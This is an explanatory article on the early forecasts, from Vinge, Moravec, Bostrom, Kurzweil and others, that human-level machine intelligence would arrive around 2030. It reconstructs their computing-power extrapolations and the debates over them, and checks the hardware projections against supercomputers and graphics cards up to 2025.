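# Human-level machine intelligence around 2030: the early projections and the forecasting record

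## Who projected human-level machines for around 2030, and what did they mean by it?

Between the late 1980s and 2005, several computer scientists and writers projected that machines would match or pass human intelligence around 2030, mostly by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave one of the plainest projections in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." By "this event" he meant the creation of intelligence greater than human. He had first put it "during the next thirty years", and he added calendar years because an acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

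Human-level machine intelligence, in the simplest sense, means a machine that can do the intellectual work a human can. Few of the forecasters used exactly that definition, and several of the dates people now attach to it were forecasts of something else.

Five years before Vinge, the AI researcher David Waltz wrote an essay for *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Waltz expected that $20 million, then the price of the most expensive supercomputer, would buy the brain's processing power by 2012 and a matching memory by about 2017. He thought it would probably take until "well beyond 2017" to understand how the mind is organised, gather the knowledge it needs and engineer the programs. The finished machine might then need up to twenty years to reach adult competence, as a person does. He thought there would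 likely be more than one such attempt. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a catalogue of published forecasts, summarises this as hardware in 2017 and human-level AI perhaps twenty years later, which omits the software work in between and so makes Waltz's forecast earlier than it was.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made two projections that people often merge. The first was in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) later described it as predicting that a $10,000 machine would have enough computing power for a whole brain by about 2020 or 2030. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* gives the date in Moravec's 1988 prediction as 2010, and Vinge reported Moravec's estimate as ten to forty years until computers equalled the brain. The most likely reason for the spread is price, since a supercomputer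 reaches any given speed long before a $10,000 machine does. A decade later, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) made the second projection, that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The paper, which a journal published in 1998, defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

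Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, gave the most exact dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a $4,000 device would match the brain's computing speed in 2019, according to a passage from page 203 quoted in a critical blog post, Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019). The usual source for his 2029 date is *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected a machine to pass a Turing test by that year, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In this test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The publisher's note in Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, attributes the 2029 date for human-level intelligence to the 1999 and 2005 books together.

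Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, adopted such dates in 2000 and found them alarming. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he argued that powerful computers would make possible forms of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics that might do uncontrollable harm and might be used by extremists. His own forecast was about computing power. *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper article in Princeton Info, quotes him as thinking it likely that by 2030 people could build, in quantity, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

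In the table, "brain-equivalent" means fast enough, on the forecaster's own estimate, to do what a human brain does.

| Year made | Forecaster | Predicted event | Predicted date | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Waltz | Brain-equivalent computer for $20 million | Processing 2012, memory about 2017 | "Seems certain" within thirty years or so |
| 1988 | Waltz | Machine with adult human competence | Well beyond 2017, then perhaps twenty years of learning | "Sufficiently likely" to start planning |
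| 1988 | Moravec | Brain-equivalent computer for $10,000 | About 2020 or 2030 | None in his 2004 account |
| 1993 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 | Would be "surprised" by a date outside the range |
| 1998 | Moravec | Brain-equivalent home computer | Before 2030 | "Will" arrive |
| 1998 | Moravec | Machines equal to people in every skill | Within half a century, so by about 2050 | "At the present rate" |
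| 1998 | Bostrom | Brain-equivalent supercomputer | Between 2004 and 2024 | "Likely" by 2025 |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Superintelligence | By 2033 | A "case for" it; in 2008, under 50% |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Brain-equivalent device for $4,000 | 2019 | A single year |
| 2000 | Joy | Mass-produced machines a million times as powerful as a PC of 2000 | By 2030 | "Likely" |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Brain-equivalent computing for $1,000 | About 2020 | An estimate |
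| 2005 | Kurzweil | Machine that passes a Turing test | 2029 | A single year |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | The Singularity | 2045 | A single year |

The AI Impacts list also includes Eder, who argued in 1993 for 2035, and Yudkowsky, who calculated in 1996 that a singularity would occur in 2021. Both relied on the growth of hardware.

### How the forecasters measured computing

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chip maker Intel. In 1965 he noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. The forecasters used the name more loosely. In his main text, Bostrom describes the law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, but he concedes in his notes that neither the doubling time nor what doubles is clear. Over thirty years, doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by about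 33,000, every eighteen months by about a million, and every year by about a billion. Joy's projection of a million-fold gain by 2030 corresponds to doubling every eighteen months.

Bostrom proposed to keep the name but apply it to the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. This quantity, called price-performance, is behind most of the dates in the table. Kurzweil recalled a 1968 computer that ran a million instructions per second and rented for $1,000 an hour. By 1990, by Moravec's figures, $1,000 bought a cheap personal computer of that speed outright. Moravec used $1,000 as his standard because he argued that humanlike machines would make sense only once their "brains" cost less than a human, say about $1,000. Nobody, he argued, would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when people are plentiful.

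A million instructions per second is one MIPS, Moravec's unit. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or comparing them. His examples from robot vision give a feel for the scale:

- 1 MIPS is enough to track a white line.
- 100 MIPS can follow a road.
- 1,000 MIPS gives a coarse sense of three-dimensional space.

He estimated the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. Even a single machine's MIPS figure depends on the job. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chess chips, so it worked like a 3-million-MIPS machine when it played chess and like a 1,000-MIPS machine at anything else.

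Later work on AI mostly measures computing speed in FLOP/s. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers that need not be whole, and FLOP/s is how many of these a machine does each second. Kurzweil counted "calculations per second" and Bostrom "ops". These units convert only roughly, since an instruction need not be an arithmetic operation, but the forecasters' estimates of the brain's speed differ by far more than any conversion error, so they meant different machines by "a computer as fast as a brain". Moravec's estimate was 10 trillion operations per second in 1988 and 100 trillion in 1998. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate was 20,000 trillion, 200 times Moravec's later figure. Bostrom allowed anything from Moravec's 100 trillion to a thousand times as much.

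### Four events under one date

The dates in the table refer to four different events: the first computer as fast as a brain, at any price; a computer that fast at a price an ordinary buyer could pay, usually put at $1,000; a machine with human abilities; and a machine that surpasses humans. The definitions don't require these events to happen together. A computer as fast as a brain would still need suitable programs to have human abilities, and a supercomputer's speed may take years to reach home computers.

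Waltz distinguished the arrival of brain-level hardware from the arrival of human-level intelligence more sharply than the other forecasters did. He called hardware probably the easiest part of the task, and wrote in his summary that brain-level power would not in itself lead to human-level systems. He said the machine he projected for 2017 would have only the potential to match human intelligence.

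Bostrom separated them too, with sections on hardware, software and the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. His "wild guess" was that neuroscience might supply the principles needed for the software by about 2012. He expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI, since AI systems would help to build better ones. The single date in his abstract is for superintelligence, so every earlier step would also have to happen by 2033.

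Moravec is harder to place. His 1998 paper forecasts when computer hardware will match the human brain. In it he also compares computing power to a flood slowly covering a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within another half century, about twenty years after his date for a home computer equivalent to the brain. On this reading, his date for full human ability is nearer 2050 than 2030. But he also wrote in the abstract that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Anyone who accepts this could easily take the hardware date as the date for the human-level machine, as Moravec himself sometimes did. He introduced his 2004 note as a history of his expectations for "human level robotic intelligence", but the dates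 in it are for reaching a number of operations per second at a given price.

Vinge forecast machines that would surpass humans. He had little doubt that if people could build a mind equal to their own, they could build a better one shortly afterwards. He based the date largely on the steady progress of hardware, but he acknowledged that the software would probably take many false starts, in which case self-aware machines would have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. It is unclear how much time his range allows for that delay. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years to hardware parity, and forty years from then is 2032, past the end of the range. His forecast also covered more than AI. Large computer networks might "wake up", people closely linked to computers might become superhumanly intelligent,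 or biologists might improve the human brain, and any of these would have made the forecast come true without a human-level machine.

Kurzweil's 2005 book covers the computing capacity of the brain and the software of intelligence in separate chapters, and dates them separately. A review on the website Fourmilab lists his dates as around 2020 for brain-equivalent computing at $1,000, around 2030 for machine intelligence indistinguishable from human, and around 2045 for the Singularity. But the passage headed "Setting a Date for the Singularity" is in the hardware chapter. Other people's summaries blur the steps further. The library catalogue's description of Kurzweil's *The age of spiritual machines* says computers will exceed the brain's memory and computational ability by 2020, "with human attributes not far behind", but gives no specific date for the second step.

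Vinge and Kurzweil used "singularity" for different events, so Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 are not competing predictions. Vinge meant the arrival of superhuman intelligence, after which existing models of the future would fail. Kurzweil placed his Singularity sixteen years after his human-level machine, when $1,000 would buy computing comparable to that of all living human brains.

Joy's sentence about 2030 concerns only the power of computers. Moravec estimated that individual AI programs had access to 500 MIPS machines in 1998. A million times that, the multiple Joy forecast, is five times Moravec's estimate for the brain. Joy's forecast therefore belongs with those for cheap brain-equivalent hardware, although he feared what people would do with it.

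The forecasters who did give a date for a machine with human abilities also set different tests for it. Kurzweil's test was conversation. Moravec's included walking and using one's hands, which goes beyond intellectual work, so a machine could pass Kurzweil's test and fail Moravec's. Waltz thought a machine would need sight, hearing and touch to learn from experience.

### Single dates, ranges and probabilities

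A single date such as 2029 is easy to remember and check, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. If a human-level machine arrives in 2031, a reader cannot tell whether the forecaster would count this as a near miss or had thought that date quite likely.

A range is more informative than a single date. Vinge's spans 25 years, and his word "surprised" suggests that he thought a date outside it unlikely. He gave no probability, though, so one reader might take the word to mean a one-in-five chance and another a one-in-fifty chance. Bostrom's range of hardware dates reflects different assumptions about the brain and about the doubling time of computing power, and he did not say how probable each assumption was. He did give a reason for ranges to widen as forecasts look further ahead. He doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Past that point, forecasters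 would have to consider what was physically feasible, and feasibility studies cannot establish when something will happen.

A probability distribution spreads the forecaster's belief over all the possible outcomes. Someone might give human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2100, and leave the other 20% for later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. The date at which the chance reaches 50%, here 2040, is that person's median forecast. For a group of forecasters, "median" usually means the middle answer.

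Bostrom is the only forecaster in the table who gave a numerical probability for his date, and he did so ten years after his paper. In a postscript of March 2008, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also make a case against, and that all things considered he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% chance. His median forecast was therefore later than 2033, the date people usually cite his paper for.

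## How were the dates worked out from computing power?

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil worked out their hardware dates in roughly the same way. They estimated how many operations per second would match a brain, looked up how many a computer could do at the time, and counted the doublings between the two. Moravec's 1998 version is the best to follow in detail, because he published his data, replied to critics and supplied numbers that the others used.

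### Moravec's calculation of 1998

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and engineers had written robot vision programs that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries the signal for one small patch of the image, such as an edge or a movement. The retina therefore makes about a million detections per image, and it handles about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. So:

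1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina by his figures. He multiplied 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 to get 100 million MIPS, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. The ratio is also rough, because he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and a full square centimetre of tissue that thick would be 1/30,000 of the brain's volume.

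The estimate is for efficient programs, not for a simulation of the brain's cells. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind programs that imitate what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, as a vision program imitates a piece of retina. Bostrom pointed out that neuroscientists did not yet know enough about the cortex, the brain's outer layer, for anyone to write such programs for it.

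The estimate also covers only the speed needed to run a mind that has already been trained. Moravec expected manufacturers to do the training on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the results into each robot.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec calculated that an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match that speed. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were about equally strong, the two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which Moravec found plausible. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain estimate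 had been a billion MIPS, an efficiency of one 300th would have sounded about as plausible. The check also depends on a search program's instructions being a fair measure of Kasparov's thinking, although he did not play by searching millions of positions.

He also used memory to check the estimate. At one byte for each of the 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, a brain stores 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which again gives 100 million MIPS. But that ratio reflects what computer buyers find convenient, as he more or less acknowledged, and there is no obvious reason for brains to share it.

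To get a date, Moravec collected the prices and speeds of about 150 machines and plotted MIPS per $1,000 from 1900 onward. The figure rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. He put the doubling time at two years in the decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. The last machine in his paper's data appendix, a 1997 Gateway personal computer, ran at 350 MIPS and cost $2,950, which is 119 MIPS per $1,000.

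To reach 100 million MIPS for $1,000, the 119 had to grow by a factor of about 840,000, or 19.7 doublings. In general:

year = 1997 + T × log₂(10⁸ / S)

Here T is the doubling time in years, S is the MIPS that $1,000 bought in 1997, and log₂ gives the number of doublings.

| Doubling time (T) | Date of a $1,000 machine | Delay if the brain needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2017 | 3.3 years |
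| 1.5 years | 2026–27 | 5 years |
| 2 years | 2036 | 6.6 years |

Moravec himself put the date in the 2020s, "at the present rate". That fits a doubling time of 14 to 20 months, whereas the 12 months he gave for the late 1990s would have produced 2017. His appendix may explain the difference. The best value it lists for 1990 is 3.5 MIPS per $1,000, and reaching 119 in 1997 took a doubling every 16 or 17 months, a pace that gives a date of 2024. When he replied to comments on the paper, he did assume yearly doubling and wrote of working towards "AI around 2020".

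The last column of the table shows why he needed only a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. A tenfold error in that estimate adds or removes only 3.3 doublings. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects all 19.7 doublings. If each takes two years instead of one, the projected date is almost twenty years later.

Anders Sandberg, whose commentary the journal published with the paper, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain. It is flat and highly specialised, and the dense three-dimensional wiring of the cortex might do far more computing. He based his own estimate on the signals passing between groups of cortical neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He thought this made Moravec's estimate too low, but a smaller ratio of brain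 to retina would make it too high. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He granted that the retina might do more or less computing for its volume than the average piece of brain. If Sandberg's hundredfold figure is right, the date moves ten years later, assuming computing power doubles every 18 months.

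The choice of $1,000 matters at least as much. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* objected that a $1,000 "brain" working forty hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that. Such machines would therefore be worth buying at a far higher price. At $100,000 they would arrive 6.6 doublings sooner, or ten years at the same doubling time. Another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody should spend $20 million straight away, if only to prove it could be done. Moravec answered that it would take hundreds of millions at least, and that hardly anyone with money expected enough from AI to pay that much.

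Semiconductor engineers warned in 1996 that the trend might have only a decade left. Moravec replied that engineers had given similar warnings in the mid-1970s, and that progress had then sped up. He was confident that existing techniques would last another decade and lead to chips with over 100,000 MIPS. From there, doubling every 26 months would be enough to reach 100 million MIPS by 2030, so his latest date allowed for a considerable slowdown.

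### How his figures changed

Moravec had been doing versions of this calculation since the early 1970s. In his 2004 account, he recalled first estimating that the brain performs about a trillion switching operations a second. Intel had begun to sell a computer on a single chip, and in 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of these chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

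In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) compared the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, and calculated in two ways that the machine was about a million times too slow.

One approach used human vision. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to a million-point image every second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one of them, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this factor to about 100,000, because a program doesn't have to apply every operation to every part of the image.

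His other method used information theory to measure a machine's power as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it could move to next, divided by the time a move takes. The PDP-10 came to about 8.5 million bits per second. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change every thousandth of a second. That gives 40 trillion bits per second, nearly 5 million times the PDP-10's figure. With the reduction for vision, the results of the two methods differ by a factor of almost fifty, so they agree less well than his round figure of a million suggests.

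He thought the gap could close in ten years. The price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as microprocessors reached mass markets, and another tenfold over the five after that. That would let a million dollars buy the power of a million PDP-10s by about 1988.

By the price list in Moravec's 1998 paper, a million dollars in 1988 bought the speed of about 2,700 PDP-10s, far less than he had predicted. Prices had fallen more slowly than he expected, and he had also overrated the small computers he started from. The cheap home computers of 1977 in the 1998 list ran at less than a tenth of a PDP-10's speed, though he had thought $1,000 already bought a machine only a little weaker than a PDP-10.

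For *Mind Children* in 1988, he made a new estimate based on the retina. He put the retina at a billion operations per second and scaled that up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion for the brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Those dates imply that the price halves every 18 months, which would put the arrival of a $10,000 machine at about 2025. This agrees with the "2020 or 2030" he remembered in 2004 for a machine at that price.

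In 1998 he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume instead of by number of neurons, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold. That change alone would have delayed the date by about five years, but his new price data showed costs falling faster than before, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

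| Year | How he estimated the brain | Result | Price of the machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations | 1 trillion operations per second | A few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1978 | Vision, and possible changes of state | About a million PDP-10s | $1 million | About 1988 |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10 trillion operations per second | $1,000 | By 2030 |
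| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 100 trillion operations per second | $1,000 | 2020s |

Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's date moved back by about forty years. His higher estimate of the brain's computing power accounts for about ten of those years, since a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings at 18 months each. The rest is mostly due to a change in how much he expected to be spent on the machine. In 1974 he imagined that a government would spend billions on one machine, but by 1998 he was waiting for the price to fall to $1,000. If "a few billion" means three, the price had to fall by a factor of 3 million, which takes more than 21 doublings, or about 32 years. Adding both delays to 1984 gives 2026. The inputs are too rough to support such an exact result, but it fits the account Moravec gave in 2004. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an Apollo programme for AI, and by the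 mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely to him.

He postponed the date again in 2009. Grace (2015), in an AI Impacts article on hardware prices, quotes him as observing that cost reductions had "abated" since 1990 and that a home computer had reached about 10,000 MIPS. He now allowed another 20 to 30 years, or until 2029 to 2039. If his target was still 100 million MIPS, he was assuming a doubling time of 18 to 27 months.

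### Does AI improve at the pace of hardware?

These calculations give a date for a machine as fast as the brain. To turn that into a date for an intelligent machine, Moravec relied on his claim that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware its researchers use.

Moravec's main evidence was that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he attributed this to AI researchers' budgets, which shrank as fast as computers improved, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years programs began to recognise speech and robots began to drive across country. Reading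 machines followed the same pattern. Good ones appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and ones that could learn unusual typefaces appeared at about 100 MIPS.

John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence and was Moravec's adviser, took the opposite view. According to Moravec, McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He jokingly said it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, the price of computing is a poor guide to when human-level machines will arrive, because breakthroughs do not follow a predictable trend.

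Either slow computers or missing ideas could explain the thirty years of slow progress. The improvement after 1990 is better evidence for Moravec's view. But methods also changed in those years, as programs that learned from examples replaced ones written by hand. Moravec thought the new methods were a result of faster computers, because faster programs had more settings than a programmer could adjust. That is plausible, but we can't tell from his examples whether the improvement came from the faster computers or the new methods.

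In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI enormously by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would endorse that. If it was the fastest computer that any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show that no AI researcher had used a fast one between 1960 and 1990, but Hanson believed that some had.

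Moravec answered that AI researchers had never had the money for supercomputers, and that the special machines AI laboratories did get were hard to use. In 1992 he had tried to run his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop computer ran at 20. On dismissing researchers, he said that giving everyone's equipment to 1% of the laboratories would multiply their computing by a hundred, which he estimated was worth about seven years of progress. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, the change would be worthwhile even with that cut.

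A few days later Moravec offered a simple model. It assumes that a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that full human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, AI arrives in year 20. If funders dismiss half of them and spend the savings on computers, it arrives in year 19. With 125 researchers it arrives in year 17, and with ten, each using a $10 million supercomputer, in year 14. He didn't recommend the last plan, because he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years.

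The model's weakness is that it doesn't account for research. Each date is the year the hardware becomes available, assuming researchers have made all the necessary discoveries by then. Hanson called this the start of a model. To finish it, Moravec would have to specify how many trials the work needs, what each costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. Hanson added that if large teams worked as efficiently as small ones, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

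Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples, which came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought them to need fast computers. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knows, and they had no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to follow improvements in hardware.

Moravec replied that the pioneers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most of intelligence is unconscious and needs great speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Without quite saying yes, Moravec wrote that larger systems would need far more experiment and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would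 pay for it. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly had vast amounts of computing power, but he still maintained that computing power set the pace "under current circumstances".

That is a weaker claim than the one in his abstract, and it may not hold for thirty years, because a factor that limits progress today may stop doing so once it becomes plentiful. Moravec thought the software would follow because evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 trials, each the life of one animal, and engineers had already repeated a good part of that development. When Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, objected that speed was only one necessary condition, Moravec asked whether a mouse could reach human intelligence. A mouse's brain is 1,000 times smaller than a person's, while the computers of early AI had fallen short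 by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument that early AI could not have succeeded on its hardware, but it doesn't establish how soon success would follow once the hardware was there.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade to make possible robots with the senses and movement of a reptile. By 1998 the power available to AI programs had grown several hundredfold, nearly on schedule, but he had pushed back his date for lizard-like robots to 2010.

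### Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil

Vinge did no calculation of his own. Three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depended largely on better hardware, and he wrote, citing *Mind Children*, that hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades.

He was more specific about how the forecast could fail. Most participants at the 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that matching hardware was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. With an 18-month doubling time, they would close that gap by 2007. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed, so computers might be too slow by a factor of 10 billion. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or fifty years, which puts the date at about 2042.

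Vinge himself thought that in the second case the Singularity might never happen, because the hardware trend would not last. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, and he expected engineers to fall behind unless machines took over more of the design work. If machines never became clever enough for this, computers would become very powerful and then stop improving. The first sign would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s. He predicted the same if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right that machines cannot think. Few of the other forecasters named a sign, with a date, that would show they were wrong.

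Bostrom used a range for the brain's computing power, with Moravec's 100 trillion (10^14) operations per second as the lower end. For the upper end, Bostrom multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He gives the result as 10^17, though the exact product is 2.5 times that. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be far lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and carry the same message.

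He measured these figures against the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 trillion operations per second. The lower figure is six doublings away, so he got 2004 for a doubling time of 12 months and 2008 for 18 months. For the upper figure he got 2015 and 2024, which match the exact product better than the rounded one. The thousandfold difference between the brain estimates changed his dates by only 11 to 16 years. These dates were for the best machines in the world, and he allowed up to ten more years, depending on funding, before AI researchers would have similar ones.

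Bostrom guessed that the principles for the software might be known by about 2012, based on evidence from neuroscience. In young animals, one part of the cortex can take over the work of another. When researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part that normally handles hearing, it learned to respond to images. Bostrom inferred that the cortex probably uses a few general learning rules rather than a vast number of special circuits, and that researchers might discover those rules fairly soon. This is a reason to think the problem is manageable, but he offered no trend or calculation for the date.

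In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 20,000 trillion calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection. With this figure, Moravec's formula gives 2024 for a $1,000 machine if speed doubles every year, and 2038 if it doubles every 18 months. Kurzweil arrived at about 2020 because he started from a faster machine. He estimated that $2,000 worth of specialised neural-network chips could already do 2 billion calculations per second in 1997, and doubling that every year for 23 years gives roughly the brain's speed.

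He also argued that the growth of computing power accelerates. By his estimate, price-performance took about three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and one year by the end. Moravec's curve also bends upwards, but his date requires only a steady doubling every 18 months. Kurzweil's date would slip by more than eleven years if doubling slowed to 18 months.

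The dates Kurzweil gave in 2005 left nine years for software development, between the arrival of cheap brain-equivalent hardware and a machine that passes a Turing test. He expected researchers to use this time to work out the brain's methods, with the help of increasingly detailed scans, and copy them into programs. Moravec allowed about as much time or more. In his reply to Duch, he described a plan for four decades of robot evolution, which, counted from 1998, would end in the late 2030s.

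### How independent are the forecasts?

These projections were not very independent, so their agreement on a date is weaker evidence that the date is right than it would be if they had been reached separately. Vinge cited Moravec for the hardware trend, and the workshop majority he reported had adopted Moravec's estimate. Bostrom took both his lower figure for the brain's computing power and his explanation of why AI had stalled before 1990 from Moravec. Kurzweil's source notes for two of his charts, *Exponential Growth of Computing* and *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*, list Moravec's file of computer data among many other sources. Foresight Institute's *hepp human equivalent processing power* also starts a discussion of the brain's computing power from Moravec's retina estimate.

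Bostrom's and Kurzweil's synapse counts are the most independent of the estimates because they don't rely on the retina. Bostrom's result was about 1,000 times Moravec's figure, and Kurzweil's was 200 times. Yet all three predicted brain-equivalent hardware before 2030, partly because the number of doublings needed grows so slowly as the target rises. They also had different machines in mind. Bostrom's higher figure was for the world's best supercomputer, whose greater speed made up for the larger target, and Kurzweil started from specialised chips. The similar dates are therefore poor evidence that anyone had estimated the brain's computing power correctly.

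The agreement also doesn't support the two assumptions that all of them needed. The first is that price-performance would keep doubling every year or two for decades. Kurzweil could have compiled his price data independently of Moravec and still found much the same curve, because both were describing the same history, and agreement about the past doesn't show that a trend will continue. The second is that suitable software would exist within a few years of the hardware. They had no curve for this and relied on arguments from evolution and neuroscience whose timing was largely guesswork.

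## Did computing power grow as projected?

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up fairly well, and Kurzweil's have not. Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power before 2010, as he expected. A consumer graphics card costing about $1,000 in 1997 money reached it in January 2025, but only by a favourable way of counting, and a shortage has since pushed the card's price far higher. Kurzweil's 2005 estimate was a hundred times Moravec's, and $1,000 still did not buy that much computing three years after his date of about 2023.

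### Supercomputers

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to do 10 trillion operations per second before 2010. This happened about six years early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Moravec reported that the cluster ran at over 10 trillion operations per second on a benchmark. Several other supercomputers had already passed that speed.

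By then Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion operations per second. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of this, and he wrote that their successors ten years later would be "more than powerful enough". That was also correct. In 2008 Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos National Laboratory for around $100 million, became the first computer to sustain 1,000 trillion operations per second. The machines reached these speeds on a real calculation, so the supercomputer forecast passes a stricter test than people usually apply to cheap machines.

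### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

US consumer prices almost exactly doubled between 1997 and January 2025, so Moravec's $1,000 was equivalent to about $2,000 by then. That month the chip company NVIDIA released the RTX 5090, a graphics card designed for drawing video games, for $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs*. Its chip has 21,760 small processors that apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once, which also suits AI. NVIDIA gives its peak speed as 104.8 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, within 5% of Moravec's target.

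Without the correction for inflation, he was about one doubling short. The cheaper RTX 5080 launched at $999 and does 56.3 trillion.

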